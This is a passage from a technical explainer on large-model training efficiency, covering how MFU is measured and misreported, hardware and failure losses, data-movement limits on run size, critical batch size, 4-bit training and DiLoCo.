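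One of the affected jobs, on 288 GPUs, appeared to be among the most efficient, with a reported MFU of 54 per cent. Its model compressed each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but Megatron-LM calculated the experts' work as if each token still had 2,048. The counters showed 26 per cent, and the corrected formula gave 18 per cent. The other mistake was to treat every layer of a mixed design as a standard layer. In one such case, the reported MFU was about 25 per cent, but the counters showed 16 per cent.

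The counters also have a weakness, because they include repeated work as well as required work. For a video model on 256 GB200s, the reported MFU was 26 per cent, while the counters showed 34 per cent. Most of the difference came from recomputing activations, which MFU excludes by design. A developer could therefore raise the counter reading by recomputing more, without finishing the training run any sooner.

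The choice of peak speed can also change the figure without any change in the training. Pedersen and colleagues followed a run on 6,144 GB200s that normally mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. For such a run they calculated one effective peak:

effective peak = total FLOP / (sum, over formats, of FLOP in that format / peak for that format)

If half the arithmetic has a peak of 2,500 trillion operations per second and half has a peak of 5,000 trillion, the effective peak is 3,333 trillion. When engineers switched the run to 16-bit numbers for debugging, it trained at about the same speed, but its MFU rose because the peak was lower. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the speed of 4-bit training by the 16-bit peak and notes that the result can exceed 100 per cent.

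Even with the same number format, some chips get closer to their official peak than others. *LLMQ* (2025) timed a large matrix multiplication on several cheaper Nvidia products. An L40S reached three quarters of its official peak, while an RTX 5060 Ti reached up to 108 per cent. Beam's developers used a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second for their GB300s. With the more common figure of 2,500 trillion, their 21 per cent of peak would be 19 per cent.

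In Beam's later training stages, MFU fell to 13.7 per cent with passages of about 32,000 tokens and to 7.7 per cent with 512,000. Part of the fall may come from attention, which the developers' formula leaves out and which can take a much larger share of the arithmetic in long passages than it did in the main run.

### Where the rest of the peak goes

Measurements from several sources allow a rough breakdown of why Llama 3.1 405B trained below peak hardware speed. An H100's official peak is based on its matrix units running at 1,830 megahertz. When Pedersen and colleagues ran a large 16-bit multiplication continuously, the GPU kept slowing its clock to stay within its power and temperature limits, and averaged 1,352 megahertz. This slowdown alone limits the chip to 74 per cent of its official peak.

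According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, matrix multiplication takes about 70 per cent of this model's execution time. Much of the remaining time goes to operations that do little arithmetic for each byte they move. Idle time in Meta's pipeline took roughly another 10 per cent on 16,384 GPUs.

| Cause | Share left after this loss | Share of peak remaining |
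|---|---|---|
| clock slowed by power and heat | 0.74 | 74% |
| operations other than matrix multiplication | 0.70 | 52% |
| idle time in the pipeline | 0.90 | 47% |
| exposed communication, slow devices and everything else | 0.88 | 41% |

The last factor is set so that the product matches the 41 per cent that Meta measured. The others come from different runs and partly overlap, so the breakdown is approximate. It suggests that tuning can speed up training less than the official peak implies. If engineers removed every loss except the slower clock, the run would be about 1.8 times as fast (0.74 / 0.41).

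Mixture-of-experts models fall further short of peak speed. Matrix multiplication takes under half of the execution time in DeepSeek-V3, partly because its many experts are too small to fill the matrix units well. Even after optimisation, sorting tokens by expert adds about 9 per cent to a layer's running time. On a 72-GPU rack, where exchanges between experts cause little delay, the main problem is often that the CPU can't start the GPU's many small programs fast enough. Nvidia's engineers reduce this delay by recording a sequence of programs once and replaying it as a unit.

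Some losses come from software problems nobody had noticed. Researchers training a robotics model on 256 H100s had left a debugging option on, so every exchange between GPUs triggered a slow check on the central processors. Removing the check raised utilisation 2.5 times. In the Beam run, a program for normalising activations occupied so much of each GPU that communication programs had to wait. Replacing it shortened each step by 10 per cent.

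One slow device can delay all the others, because the devices have to exchange results before the next step. Beam's developers found that Python, the language of their training program, was clearing unused memory at different times on different devices, so they made every device do it at the same time, once every 50 steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that assigning servers at random in a 512-GPU cluster can also slow training by a factor of two or three, through network congestion.

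### When arithmetic outgrows bandwidth

A new chip can have a lower MFU than the old one and still train the same model faster. Fernandez and colleagues compared A100s with H100s, using the best layout they found for each, and MFU fell from 59.7 per cent on the A100s to 40.8 per cent on the H100s. The H100 does 16-bit arithmetic about 3.2 times as fast as the A100, but its memory and NVLink bandwidths are only about 1.5 times as high.

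A simple calculation gives almost the same fall. Suppose arithmetic takes a share U of each step on the old chip, and the rest of the step goes to moving data with no overlap. If the new chip does arithmetic *a* times as fast and moves data *b* times as fast, then

new MFU = U / (U + (1 − U) × a/b)

With U = 0.597, a = 3.17 and b = 1.5, the new MFU is 41 per cent. Arithmetic takes less than a third of its former time, but data movement still takes two thirds of its former time, so it takes up a larger share of each step. The H100s trained about 2.2 times as fast, based on multiplying each chip's measured MFU by its peak speed.

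Between the H100 and the GB300, 16-bit arithmetic became about 2.5 times as fast and the links between GPUs twice as fast. If all the data movement in the step went over those links, a run would fall from 41 to 36 per cent of peak speed by the formula. The 72-GPU rack can offset some of this drop by keeping more of the traffic on the fast links.

MFU is therefore a poor measure of how skilfully engineers tuned systems from different hardware generations. A developer choosing between chips needs to know how much training each one does per dollar. Patel and Nishball estimate that a GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, so it is the better buy if it trains more than 1.6 times as fast, whatever its MFU.

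### Adding more devices

Fernandez and colleagues also found that training wasted more electricity on 2,048 H100s than on 128. Each GPU in the larger cluster did 37 per cent less work but drew only 6 per cent less power, because a GPU waiting for data uses almost as much power as a busy one. Each GPU processed the same amount of text per step at both sizes, so the total batch grew with the cluster.

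A fixed training procedure doesn't allow that, but the team also tested a constant batch of 32 passages on 16 to 256 H100s, choosing the best layout at each size. MFU fell from 40 per cent to under 15, so 16 times as many GPUs trained the model less than six times as fast. The largest setup had only one passage for every eight GPUs, so the test overstates the problem for a big run. But MFU still fell by more than 30 per cent when they trained models of 7 and 70 billion parameters on 512 to 2,048 GPUs.

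Newer training setups seem to lose much less speed as GPUs are added. In Patel and Nishball's tests of Llama 3 70B with 16-bit numbers, MFU fell only from 54.5 to 53.7 per cent as the number of H100s rose from 64 to about 2,000. These runs combined data parallelism with tensor and pipeline parallelism, whereas Fernandez and colleagues measured their 37 per cent fall in runs that used only sharding. When they added tensor parallelism to their 2,048-GPU run, throughput rose by 53 per cent. On GB300 racks, Nvidia reports that both TorchTitan and JAX kept 97 per cent of their speed per GPU when scaled from 256 to 1,024 GPUs.

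Better layouts and larger racks have therefore removed much of the loss that the 2024 study found with sharding. This result applies less to a run whose batch can't grow, because Patel and Nishball enlarged the batch as they added GPUs. Meta's run is better evidence for that case. Meta kept the batch the same when it went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, and training became about 1.9 times as fast.

The largest public benchmark results come from MLPerf Training 6.0, an industry test that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a target quality. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports two results on 8,192 GPUs. Microsoft Azure trained Llama 3.1 405B to the target in 7.07 minutes on GB200s, and CoreWeave, a cloud company, trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.02 minutes on GB300s. These results show that current software can coordinate that many GPUs, but working out how much speed each added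 GPU contributed would require times for the same models on smaller clusters.

Runs this short also make large clusters look more dependable than they are. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the average time between failures of a typical GPU at 80,000 to 100,000 hours. At the lower figure, a cluster of 8,192 GPUs would have a failure about every ten hours, so a seven-minute run has about a 1 per cent chance of having one. A run that lasts weeks will have many, and its developers have to save its state regularly and repeat the work lost in each failure.

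### Failures and restarts

MFU usually describes the time when a run is making progress. The other part of its efficiency is the share of elapsed time that counts as progress, which *MoFa* (2025) calls the effective training time ratio:

effective training time ratio = training time / (training time + start-up + fault recovery + saving checkpoints)

*L4* (2025), a study of failures on a shared training platform, found that 74 per cent happened while the model was training rather than during preparation. Such a failure usually destroys all the work since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and optimiser state from which a run can restart.

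Beam's developers published an unusually detailed account of their training run on 6,144 GPUs. It lasted 21.9 days, including 1.7 days when the cluster was doing other work. Excluding those 1.7 days, the run recovered from an interruption about once every 4.7 hours, or 103 times in total. A typical recovery took 5.5 minutes to detect the fault, shut down and find replacement machines, and another 4.2 minutes to start the training program.

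After a restart, the run trained slowly for a while. Half the recoveries took more than 34 minutes to reach 90 per cent of normal speed, and in 19 cases the run failed again before it had fully recovered. The developers estimated the total time lost to a typical restart at about an hour. These slow periods reduced the average MFU from 21 to 18 per cent.

Only 77 per cent of the run's 21.9 days went to steps that contributed to the final model. Its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) was 18 per cent, so over the whole period it used about 14 per cent of the hardware's peak arithmetic capacity. Llama 3.1 405B had an MFU of 41 per cent and an effective training time of a little over 90 per cent, so its training used about 37 per cent of peak capacity.

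Better recovery from faults can speed up a run as much as faster training steps can. Beam's developers restarted training for the last fifth of its steps with changes to their fault alarms, hardware checks and checkpoint schedule. The share of time spent on useful steps rose from 73 to 92 per cent, which makes a run 1.26 times faster without changing the speed of any step. Removing the remaining interruptions could add only about another 8 per cent.

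The problem grows with the number of devices, because the expected time between failures is the average for a single device divided by the number of devices. Beam had one interruption for every 29,000 GPU-hours, about three times the rate that *FFTrainer* gives for GPU failures, which excludes failures of networks, host computers and software. At Beam's rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 17 minutes. With Beam's method of recovery, it would usually fail again before returning to full speed. Runs of that size need far more reliable systems, or ways to replace a faulty machine without restarting all the others.

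A few machines can cause many of the interruptions. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s between August and December 2025. Three of its 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators had to leave a server out of a job. The cluster could also retry failed jobs automatically, about every 11 minutes. A third of these retry sequences ended in a successful restart, 2.7 times the success rate of manual recovery, but retrying did not help when the fault was still there.

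Beam's developers used the 16 servers in the best condition out of the 18 in each rack. The other two were spares that ran less important jobs until the main run needed them. MFU doesn't count these spares, although the developer has to pay for them.

### Text generation in reinforcement learning

After the main training run, developers often improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and an optimiser updates the model to make successful behaviour more likely. These updates resemble ordinary training, but generating the attempts uses the hardware very differently.

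A language model generates a passage one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU reads the model's weights from memory and uses each weight for only 2 FLOP per passage. Generating 32 passages together therefore gives about 32 FLOP per byte with 16-bit weights. An H100 needs about 295 FLOP per byte to reach its peak arithmetic speed, so it runs at 11 per cent of that speed at most. Generating more passages together raises the speed until the attention keys and values, which the GPU must store and read separately for each passage, take up too much memory or bandwidth.

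Memory can therefore already be running at full speed at an MFU of 11 per cent. Tokens per second, or the share of peak memory bandwidth in use, is a better measure of how well a developer has tuned this phase.

In reinforcement learning, generating text can take up most of the hardware. Beam's run used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, with 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs generating text for every GPU that updated the model. Between 80 and 84 per cent of the GPUs were therefore generating text, and the training program's MFU would cover only the remaining 16 to 20 per cent. Even those GPUs could run short of work if the generated text arrived too slowly.

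Beam's developers used the spare arithmetic capacity by training a small model to guess the next seven tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. Checking several tokens together requires more arithmetic but reads the weights only once. In tests on four B300s, this made generation 1.9 to 3 times as fast.

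## How large can a training run grow before data movement stops it?

Developers have enlarged their training runs mainly by adding devices, because a run that goes on for too long finishes with outdated hardware and methods. As devices are added, each does a smaller share of the work and has to exchange more data per unit of arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a three-month run can get. On H100s, utilisation starts to fall at around 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 500 times the amount used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Better links between devices might raise that to about 10³⁰ FLOP. Runs much beyond 10³¹ FLOP would be impossible with any number of devices.

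### A simplified network

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph replace the transformer with a stack of identical blocks, each of which multiplies the tokens' vectors by two large matrices. In a mixture-of-experts version, each block has several pairs of matrices and sends each token through one pair. They leave out normalisation, the comparison of tokens in attention, and other operations that take little arithmetic but still take time, so their estimates are optimistic.

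The work of training can be divided among devices in only two ways. Data and tensor parallelism split a single multiplication among them, while pipeline and expert parallelism assign different multiplications to different devices.

Splitting a matrix multiplication across devices requires the least data movement when each device's share is shaped like a cube. Multiplying an I × K matrix by a K × J matrix takes I × J × K multiplications, which is the volume of a box with those sides. Each device takes a smaller box, and the two input matrices it reads and the output matrix it writes are three faces of that box. A cube has the smallest total face area for its volume. For example, a cube with sides of 4,096 has about 50 million numbers on the three faces, while a 65,536 × 4,096 × 256 box has the same volume but about 286 million numbers on its faces.

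Data parallelism splits each matrix multiplication only along its token dimension, and tensor parallelism splits it along the other two, so large clusters need both. Pipeline parallelism shrinks the token dimension further, because keeping 100 stages busy takes about 200 micro-batches, which leaves each multiplication with only 1/200 of the tokens.

Larger runs leave each device with less arithmetic per update. Suppose a developer doubles the number of weights and also doubles the training text, following the common rule of about 20 tokens per weight. The run needs four times the arithmetic, so it needs four times as many devices to finish in the same three months. But if the batch size stays the same, each update has only twice as much arithmetic, so each device does half as much per update as before.

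### The latency limit

However training is split across devices, each update needs the weights from the previous update, and each layer needs the output of the layer before it. These steps have to happen in order, and each adds a small delay that more devices can't remove.

In the simplified network, a block has two multiplications in the forward pass, and the backward pass has to wait for two more. With L blocks and a delay of τ for each multiplication and the communication after it, an update takes at least 4Lτ. Training on D tokens in batches of b takes D/b updates, so

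minimum time = (D / b) × 4 × L × τ

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks and a delay of 9 microseconds. They measured about 4.5 microseconds for even a tiny matrix multiplication on an A100, and the rest allows for the network. The limit for a three-month run follows in a few steps:

- Each update takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
- Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion updates.
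- At 4 million tokens each, these updates process about 8,800 trillion tokens.
- At 20 tokens per weight, the largest model has about 440 trillion weights.
- Training it takes 6 × weights × tokens, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Latency hardly matters for current runs. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 1.2 million updates and 126 layers, the same formula gives a minimum training time of about an hour and a half, while the arithmetic took 68 days at 40 per cent utilisation. A real transformer layer has more multiplications in sequence than the formula assumes, but the minimum would still be hours.

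The limit depends on the squares of the batch size, the number of blocks and the delay, so the paper describes it as accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. Halving the delay would quadruple the limit. If systems tuning somehow removed the 4.5 microseconds of delay inside the GPU, the limit would rise to about 10³² FLOP.

The delay could also be longer than 9 microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it doesn't depend on how many devices communicate, but it grows with the number of devices in the all-reduce formula that Janapa Reddi uses. With 64 devices and 1 microsecond per message, that formula gives 126 microseconds, which would lower the limit to about 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI's summary of the research, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, acknowledges that the delay of a common all-reduce method grows as servers are added, but it grows more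 slowly than in this formula. A network with more direct connections could in principle avoid this growth.

### Where utilisation starts to fall

Bandwidth becomes a problem well before latency does. To find out when, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that searches the possible layouts for the smallest cluster able to finish a given run in three months. The table shows the size of run at which utilisation falls below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain:

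| Hardware | Ordinary model, FLOP | Mixture-of-experts model, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| same, with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100s all connected at NVLink speed | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed and a tenth of the latency | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| unlimited network bandwidth and a tenth of the latency | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

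Using faster links or reducing latency raises the limit much less than doing both. Training runs on A100s can reach 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly more than on the newer H100s, because arithmetic speed improved more from the A100 to the H100 than links and memory did.

The program already picks the fastest layout it can find, so a better parallelism planner would not raise these figures, but newer hardware could. In the paper's simplified formula, the bandwidth limit on run size rises with the fourth power of the bandwidth leaving each server and falls with the square of the server's arithmetic speed. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 18 times the outgoing bandwidth of an eight-GPU H100 server and 23 times the arithmetic speed. If memory bandwidth has kept pace with arithmetic, the limit rises about 200-fold, to 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. At about that size, latency would start to reduce utilisation anyway.

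These results also assume that GPUs never fail, that tokens spread evenly among experts, and that most communication overlaps with computation. The assumption about failures is especially optimistic. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 2.6 million H100s for three months, even if every GPU ran at full speed. A cluster that size would be interrupted about every 40 seconds at the rate Beam's developers reported. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect failures at this scale to be difficult but probably manageable.

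### Critical batch size

Both limits depend on how many tokens each update can usefully process. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, and a larger batch reduces the noise. While the estimate is very noisy, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates needed. Once the estimate is fairly accurate, adding tokens barely changes the update.

The critical batch size marks the transition between the two. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with two formulas:

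tokens needed = fewest possible tokens × (1 + B / B_crit)

updates needed = fewest possible updates × (1 + B_crit / B)

At a tenth of the critical batch size, a run needs 10 per cent more tokens than the minimum but 11 times the minimum number of updates. At the critical batch size, it needs twice the minimum of both. At four times the critical batch size, it needs five times the minimum number of tokens and 1.25 times the minimum number of updates.

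A developer can therefore always use more devices by enlarging the batch, but beyond the critical size most of the extra arithmetic is wasted. MFU counts the extra tokens as useful work, so it doesn't show the waste. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate also leaves out some of the extra arithmetic, because they assume training at the critical batch size with the usual 20 tokens per weight. By these formulas, half of the tokens at that batch size serve only to save time.

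### How fast the critical batch size grows

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of the amount of arithmetic in the run, so a run with a million times more arithmetic could use batches ten times larger. They base this on a 2018 theory by McCandlish and colleagues, which relates the critical batch size to the noise in the gradient. As a model improves, its errors get smaller, and it takes more examples to determine which way to correct them.

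The estimate also relies on the assumption that larger models have more layers. In a formula fitted to models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained in 2022, the number of layers grows with the number of weights to the power 0.27. Larger batches raise the limit and more layers lower it, and under these assumptions the two effects roughly cancel.

More recent studies mostly find that batches can grow faster. Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of language models and found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on the size of the model. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues (2024) found almost the same exponent. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, studied the optimal batch size instead, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of text. He modelled the loss as

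loss = E + A / N^α + B / M^β + C / K^γ

where N is the number of weights, M the batch size in tokens, K the number of updates, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. For a fixed number of tokens, M × K is constant, so a larger batch lowers the third term but raises the fourth. The best compromise grows with the number of tokens to the power 0.566.

The table compares what these formulas give for Llama 3.1 405B and for a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The second column is far beyond any run the researchers tested:

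| Formula | Batch for 15.6 trillion tokens | Batch for 260 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumption | 9 million | 27 million |
| Zhang and colleagues, critical size | 28 million | 105 million |
| Schaipp, optimal size | 20 million | 96 million |

Llama's batch grew to 16.8 million tokens, already larger than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. When they used Zhang and colleagues' formula in their simulation, utilisation started to fall at around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸, Epoch AI reports. With an even steeper formula from DeepSeek, it started to fall at 3 × 10³³. The threshold therefore varies by a factor of more than 100,000 depending on an exponent that researchers have measured only in much smaller runs.

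In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that the growth continues. They took copies of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, saved at different points in training. They continued training from each copy for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch size that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss at smaller sizes. This critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 16.8 million tokens in both models. The noise measure from the 2018 theory underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, which also weakens the basis for the sixth-root assumption.

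If the critical batch size stayed at 16.8 million tokens while the number of layers kept growing, then under the simplified formulas utilisation would fall at about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and training would reach the latency limit at about 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Both figures are within a factor of about two of the original estimates, so the recent studies either leave the limits roughly unchanged or raise them considerably. Merrill and colleagues' result doesn't rule out the higher estimates, because the critical batch size may plateau within each run but at a higher level in runs with more data. They say it is unclear whether their measurements fit the square-root rule.

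Other training methods may allow larger batches. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that in a test on 10.4 billion tokens, batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens reached losses within 0.004 of one another. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch size of only about 0.9 million tokens for that much text, though they defined critical batch size differently and used a different training method.

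### Ways past the limits

Epoch AI considers larger batches the most plausible way to go further. A different optimiser might help. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) finds that Muon, a newer optimiser, needs fewer tokens than the standard one, Adam, and that this saving doesn't shrink as batches grow past the critical size. Optimisers that measure how the gradient changes might allow much larger batches, but those measurements take a lot of compute and are unreliable for large models.

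Developers could also make models wider instead of deeper. Wider matrices provide more work to split across devices with tensor parallelism, and fewer layers mean fewer delays in each update. If depth stayed constant while batches grew as assumed, the latency limit would rise by many orders of magnitude. The main uncertainty is how much quality a shallow model would lose. The models from 2022 reflect the depths developers chose at the time, but Hoffmann and colleagues didn't test whether those choices were best.

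Training on fewer than 20 tokens per weight would reduce the number of updates, but the model would be worse for the same amount of computation. Many developers use more than 20, because a smaller model trained on more text takes less computation to run. Llama 3.1 405B used about 39 tokens per weight. With the same batch size and depth, that ratio halves the latency limit, although Bergsma and colleagues' results suggest that more text would also allow larger batches.

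Cutting latency to a tenth would raise the latency limit 100-fold without changing the training procedure. But according to Epoch AI, latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important hardware specification. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that present technology allows more than a tenfold reduction, because that would already bring the delay between GPUs to only a few times the delay for a GPU to reach its own memory.

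### How close the largest runs are

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that H100 utilisation would start to fall at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a run 400 times as large. Leading developers now disclose little about their training, and there are no confirmed figures for the largest closed models of 2026. If runs have kept growing four- to fivefold a year, as they did until 2024, the largest would now use around 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI expected runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years, but a 400-fold increase at that rate would take closer to four years, until about 2028.

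Electricity could become scarce at a similar scale. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates that the 1 to 5 gigawatt data-centre campuses under discussion for 2030 could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Spreading a run over many sites in the United States might allow up to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, if the connections between them were fast enough. Cost would be a problem too. At the 2024 rental price of about $3.50 an hour for an H100, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $20 billion even if every chip ran at full speed, and a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost about $1 trillion.

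## How much more is gained by changing the procedure to suit the hardware?

Llama 3.1 405B could have trained at most about 1.8 times as fast on the same chips with the same training procedure. Developers often gain more by changing the procedure to suit the hardware. They use numbers with fewer bits, let groups of devices train for a while without exchanging gradients, or design the model around the network connecting the devices. All three changes can affect what the model learns, so developers have to weigh the speed-up against any loss of quality.

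### Scaling factors and block formats

A 4-bit number has only 16 possible patterns. On Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, they stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Most weights and gradients are far smaller than 0.5, so the software divides them by a scaling factor that turns the largest into 6. It stores the factor and multiplies the result by it after the calculation.

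Suppose the largest value in a group is 0.12. The scaling factor is then 0.02, so a value of 0.045 becomes 2.25, rounds to 2 and ends up as 0.04. If the group also contained a value of 1.2, the factor would be 0.2, and 0.045 would become 0.225 and round to zero. Block formats limit this error by giving each small block of values its own factor.

DeepSeek-V3 trained mostly with 8-bit numbers, using one scaling factor for every 128 activations and one for every 128 × 128 square of weights. The 4-bit format MXFP4 has a factor for every 32 values, but each factor must be a power of two. In the worst case, the factor is almost twice as large as needed, so the largest value is scaled to about 3 instead of 6, and the bit patterns for 4 and 6 go unused. Nvidia's NVFP4 has a factor for every 16 values and allows finer steps between factors. Those 16 values share an 8-bit factor, so each value takes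 4.5 bits in total.

### How much faster training gets

According to Nvidia's paper *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the GB200 and GB300 chips multiply matrices twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. With 4-bit numbers, the GB200 is four times as fast as with 16-bit ones, and the GB300 is six times as fast. Training as a whole speeds up less because attention scores, normalisation and the optimiser still use 16 or 32 bits. Nvidia also recommends keeping about 15 per cent of the network's weight layers in higher precision.

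Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the gain. Matrix multiplication takes about 70 per cent of execution time in Llama 3.1 405B and a little under half in DeepSeek-V3. If 85 per cent of that work used the smaller format, a training step would speed up as follows:

| Speed of the smaller format, relative to 16-bit | 70% matrix multiplication | 50% matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (8-bit) | 1.42 times | 1.27 times |
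| 4 times (4-bit, GB200) | 1.81 times | 1.47 times |
| 6 times (4-bit, GB300) | 1.98 times | 1.55 times |
| 8 times (hypothetical 2-bit) | 2.09 times | 1.59 times |
| unlimited | 2.47 times | 1.74 times |

The estimate leaves out the time needed to convert numbers between formats and the time saved by moving less data. Raina and colleagues measured a 1.5-fold gain from 8-bit training on AMD GPUs, which is close to the figure in the first row. But the mixed-format run that Pedersen and colleagues followed was about as fast in 16 bits, so something other than arithmetic was probably limiting its speed.

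*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 432 trillion FLOP a second per GPU for DeepSeek-V3. That is 43.7 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak but only about 22 per cent of its 8-bit peak. It is unclear how much the 8-bit format contributed without a 16-bit run of the same model for comparison.

### What lower precision does to the model

DeepSeek's engineers tested 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion weights, and found that it reduced accuracy by less than 0.25 per cent compared with 16-bit training. They considered a full set of such comparisons too expensive for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

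Training in 4 bits needs more precautions. Nvidia's engineers found that it fails if every weight layer uses the format, because of the last few layers. They round gradients at random, so that 2.25 has a 75% chance of becoming 2 and a 25% chance of becoming 3, which keeps the average correct. For part of the backward pass, they mix neighbouring values before rounding to spread out unusually large ones. They also scale weights in 16 × 16 squares so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights, even though one reads the matrix by rows and the other by columns.

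With these measures, they trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed within 1 per cent of an 8-bit run's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5 per cent higher. The model scored 62.58 per cent on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 per cent for the 8-bit run. Its average coding score was 56.7, compared with 59.5, a difference the engineers suspect was noise.

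Closing a gap of 1.5 per cent in loss can take a lot of extra training. In another test, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens had a loss about 1.5 per cent higher with NVFP4 than with 16-bit training, and about 2.5 per cent higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36 per cent more text to match NVFP4. At that rate, NVFP4 would need at least 50 per cent more text to match 16-bit training, which would cancel most of a 1.8-fold speed-up. Developers can avoid some of this extra training by switching to 16 bits near the end, which narrows the gap.

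The largest published test is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion weights, of which it uses 55 billion for each token. Nvidia trained it in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens. For comparison, the engineers took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in 16 bits. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the main run's loss was on average less than 0.4 per cent higher than the loss of the 16-bit copies.

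The copies had already trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits, so we can't infer from them how good a model trained entirely in 16 bits would have been. In the first two comparisons the gap was still growing slightly, from about 0.28 to 0.34 per cent. In the third it shrank to 0.03 per cent, but by then training was becoming unstable in both formats.

The run became unstable twice. The first instability came after about 8 trillion tokens, and the engineers traced it to a change meant to speed up communication. They had begun adding up the output layer's gradients in 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, and rounding had erased small contributions from parts of the model that predict further ahead. They fixed it by returning to an earlier checkpoint and switching back to 32 bits. The second instability came at around 16 trillion tokens, and they never found its cause. Switching the whole model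 to 16 bits did not help, so they restarted from an earlier point, began lowering the learning rate sooner and cut the run to 20 trillion tokens.

Better recipes may reduce the loss gap further. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 7 billion weights, reports a gap of 0.59 per cent with its method and 0.94 per cent with Nvidia's. However, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026) warns that results from medium-sized models may not hold for larger production runs.

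Developers can't keep halving the number of bits. Two more halvings from 4 bits leave a single bit per value, which can record little more than the value's sign. The scaling factors also take up a growing share of the storage. With one 8-bit factor for every 16 values, they would make up a fifth of a 2-bit format. Each halving also speeds up a smaller part of the step. In the table's Llama example, going from 4 to 2 bits on GB200-like hardware makes a step only 16 per cent faster, even if the model still trains properly.

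### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, reduces how often devices exchange updates. It divides the devices into groups that each train a full copy of the model on different data, using an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW. After perhaps 30 steps, the groups average their changes to each weight. If a weight started at 1.00 and two groups moved it to 0.90 and 0.94, the average change is a decrease of 0.08. A second optimiser treats this average as a gradient, adds momentum from earlier rounds and gives every group the same new weight.

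The saving could make it practical to train a very large model across two data centres. At 40 per cent utilisation on 16,384 H100s, a step of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 6.3 seconds. If the two sites exchanged 16-bit gradients at every step, each would have to receive about 1,000 gigabits a second to avoid slowing the run. If they exchanged data only every 30 steps, each would need an average of 34 gigabits a second, or about 9 if each weight were sent in 4 bits.

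Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism on the same amount of text, with the batch size and learning rates tuned for each method. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was:

| Weights | 1 group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
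| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

DiLoCo does better as models grow and worse as the number of groups rises. In further tests on models with 4 and 10 billion weights, it reached a lower loss than data parallelism with less than a hundredth of the communication. The largest of these models trained on 200 billion tokens, about a hundredth of Nemotron 3 Ultra's total.

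With a single group, DiLoCo saves no communication but still lowers the loss, so part of its benefit must come from the second optimiser. DiLoCo also works well with larger batches, which could ease the limit that critical batch size places on large runs.

### Slow links, distant sites and failures

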